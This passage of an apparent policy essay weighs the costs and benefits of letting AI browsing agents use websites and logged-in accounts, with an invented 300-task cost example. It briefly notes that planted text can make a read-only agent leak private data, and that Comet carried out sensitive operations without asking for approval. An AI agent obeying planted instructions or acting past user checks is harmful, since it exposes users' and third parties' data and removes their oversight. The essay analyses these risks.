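The technical part of the argument has dated faster than the legal part. Rinehart, who opposes a mandate, noted in February that private companies were already working on the problem, including one for which Parag Agrawal, a former Twitter chief executive, had raised $100 million. Agents have also improved a lot since Imas and Fradkin's attempt. The legal part has changed too, because the Ninth Circuit's August ruling favoured an agent that worked through the user's own browser. But a site may still block an agent it detects, and the essay's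 point about incentives fits Amazon's behaviour. The first condition now looks too narrow, since it would exclude cloud agents such as dots and Muse.

### Who loses most?

**Disabled users** may lose the most time when a site blocks agents. A seat map that takes a sighted person a minute can take a blind person much longer with a screen reader, or be unusable. *Morae* (2025) cites earlier research that found desktop agents made computer tasks simpler for blind and low-vision people than screen readers did. Its own field study followed only four people for a week, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

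Approval steps are also harder for these users. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026), a case study of one low-vision technology expert, cites research finding that developers design such agents mainly for sighted people, which makes them difficult for blind and low-vision users to supervise. If a confirmation screen doesn't work with a screen reader, the user has to approve an action without knowing what it is or give up the task. An accessible confirmation screen would limit these users far less than a ban would.

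**People with little time for paperwork** would benefit from an agent that fills in forms, but there is little evidence on how many use one. The closest figure is that 2.3% of Comet requests involved completing a job application. Agents also did badly on job-search tasks in *ClawBench*. Sonnet 4.6 completed none of the eight, and anti-bot checks blocked tasks on the job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter. In April 2026, a right of access would therefore have helped these users only if agents had also been more reliable.

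A ban on logins has little effect on researchers who read public pages, but it prevents others from studying social networks through volunteers' accounts. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that stopped because a site blocked agents, so this loss may be important, but its size is not yet known.

Restrictions can hurt **small rivals of large platforms**. A little-known shop may miss customers whose agents would have found its cheaper kettle, and a small developer may find that sites accept only agents from large companies. In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) supports verified identities for agents but warns that a handful of identity providers could become a cartel. She proposes simpler registration and exemptions for small developers. Exemptions would help hobbyists, but sites would know less about the exempt agents.

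### An invented example with 300 tasks

Suppose a user delegates 300 tasks a year and each saves 6 minutes, or 30 hours in total. The agent does 200 of them on public pages, 80 involve reading inside accounts, and 20 involve paying or posting. These numbers are invented, though 6 minutes is not far from the 4.4 minutes a person took on the typical *ClawBench* task.

| Restriction | Tasks the agent can do | Time saved in a year |
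|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 0 | 0 hours |
| Logged-out use only | 200 | 20 hours |
| Read-only login | 280 | 28 hours |
| Login, with a half-minute approval for each payment or post | 300 | 29 hours 50 minutes |
| Login without approvals | 300 | 30 hours |

Approvals cost this user only ten minutes a year. Keeping the agent logged out costs ten hours.

Mistakes also carry an expected loss. If there are 20 payments or posts a year, 1 in 2,000 goes wrong despite the approval step, and each mistake costs $500, the expected loss is $5 a year (20 × 1/2,000 × $500). If each mistake costs $20,000, it is $200 a year.

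Login with approvals saves 1 hour 50 minutes more than a read-only login, which is worth about $37 if the user values an hour at $20. At that value, the two options break even when a mistake costs about $3,700, so login with approvals is clearly better if a mistake costs $500 and clearly worse if it costs $20,000. The same user could therefore reasonably let an agent order groceries but only read a brokerage account.

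### Which assumptions change the ranking?

**The example overstates how much time logged-out agents would save, because more of the work happens inside accounts.** With Comet's mix of requests, a logged-out agent would save at most about 15 of the 30 hours. An agent with a read-only login would save only about 20, because it couldn't edit documents or change settings.

**The agent often fails.** Suppose the user needs 2 minutes to discover each failure. An agent that completes 80% of the 300 tasks then saves 22 hours instead of 30, and one that completes a third saves only about 3 hours 20 minutes. That difference is larger than the gap between logged-out use and login with approvals. Price can matter just as much. Fable 5's 100 test tasks cost $581 in Anthropic fees, or almost $6 each, while the 6 minutes that a completed task saves this user are worth $2. The test tasks were probably harder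 than most errands, and although subscribers don't pay by the task, someone still has to cover the cost.

Planted text may get even a read-only agent to leak the private data it reads. Read-only account access saves this user 8 hours, worth $160. If a leak costs $10,000 and happens in 1 of every 2,000 reading tasks, the expected loss is $400 a year, so logged-out use is the best option. At 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $40 and the login is worth having. Published attack tests don't measure how often ordinary users encounter attacks, so they can't establish which rate is closer to the truth.

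**The user approves without reading.** Suppose the agent gets 1 in 200 payments or posts wrong, and a careful user catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, leaving the 1 in 2,000 used above. A user who always clicks "yes" catches none, so the expected loss at $500 per mistake rises from $5 to $50. The extra two hours are worth only $40, so the read-only login is the better choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive operations while Comet proceeded on its own once started, so some users couldn't check such operations beforehand.

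**Other people bear the harm.** Suppose the accounts contain messages from 400 people, and each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a leak that costs each of them $100. The expected harm is $200 a year, more than the $160 that the user gains from letting the agent read the accounts. But the user doesn't count that harm, so the user will choose the login. The patients' support group has the same problem, because the members whose stories the agent reads don't share in the time it saves.

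### Agent-run accounts on social networks

When an agent runs its own account, most of the burden can fall on other people even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 posts a year, again saving its owner 6 minutes each, or 100 hours. If 500 people spend 5 seconds on each post before realizing it is of no use to them, they lose about 694 hours. The owner has no reason to stop, because the posts take almost no time or money to produce.

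Approval works badly here. At half a minute per post, it would take the owner about 8 hours, and it would save readers time only if the owner, who benefits from posting, rejected some posts. A label could help more. If it let readers skip each post after one second, the time they lose would fall to about 139 hours, although some would skip posts they might have liked. Limiting the number of posts or accounts reduces the lost time in proportion.

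The result is very different if readers want the posts. Five seconds spent reading a flood warning isn't a loss, and one useful warning could be worth more than all the time the owner saves. The value of an agent-run account therefore depends mainly on its readers, while an agent that changes a flight mainly benefits the traveller. A network can partly judge an account's value to readers by whether people choose to follow it, but not by how much time its owner saves.
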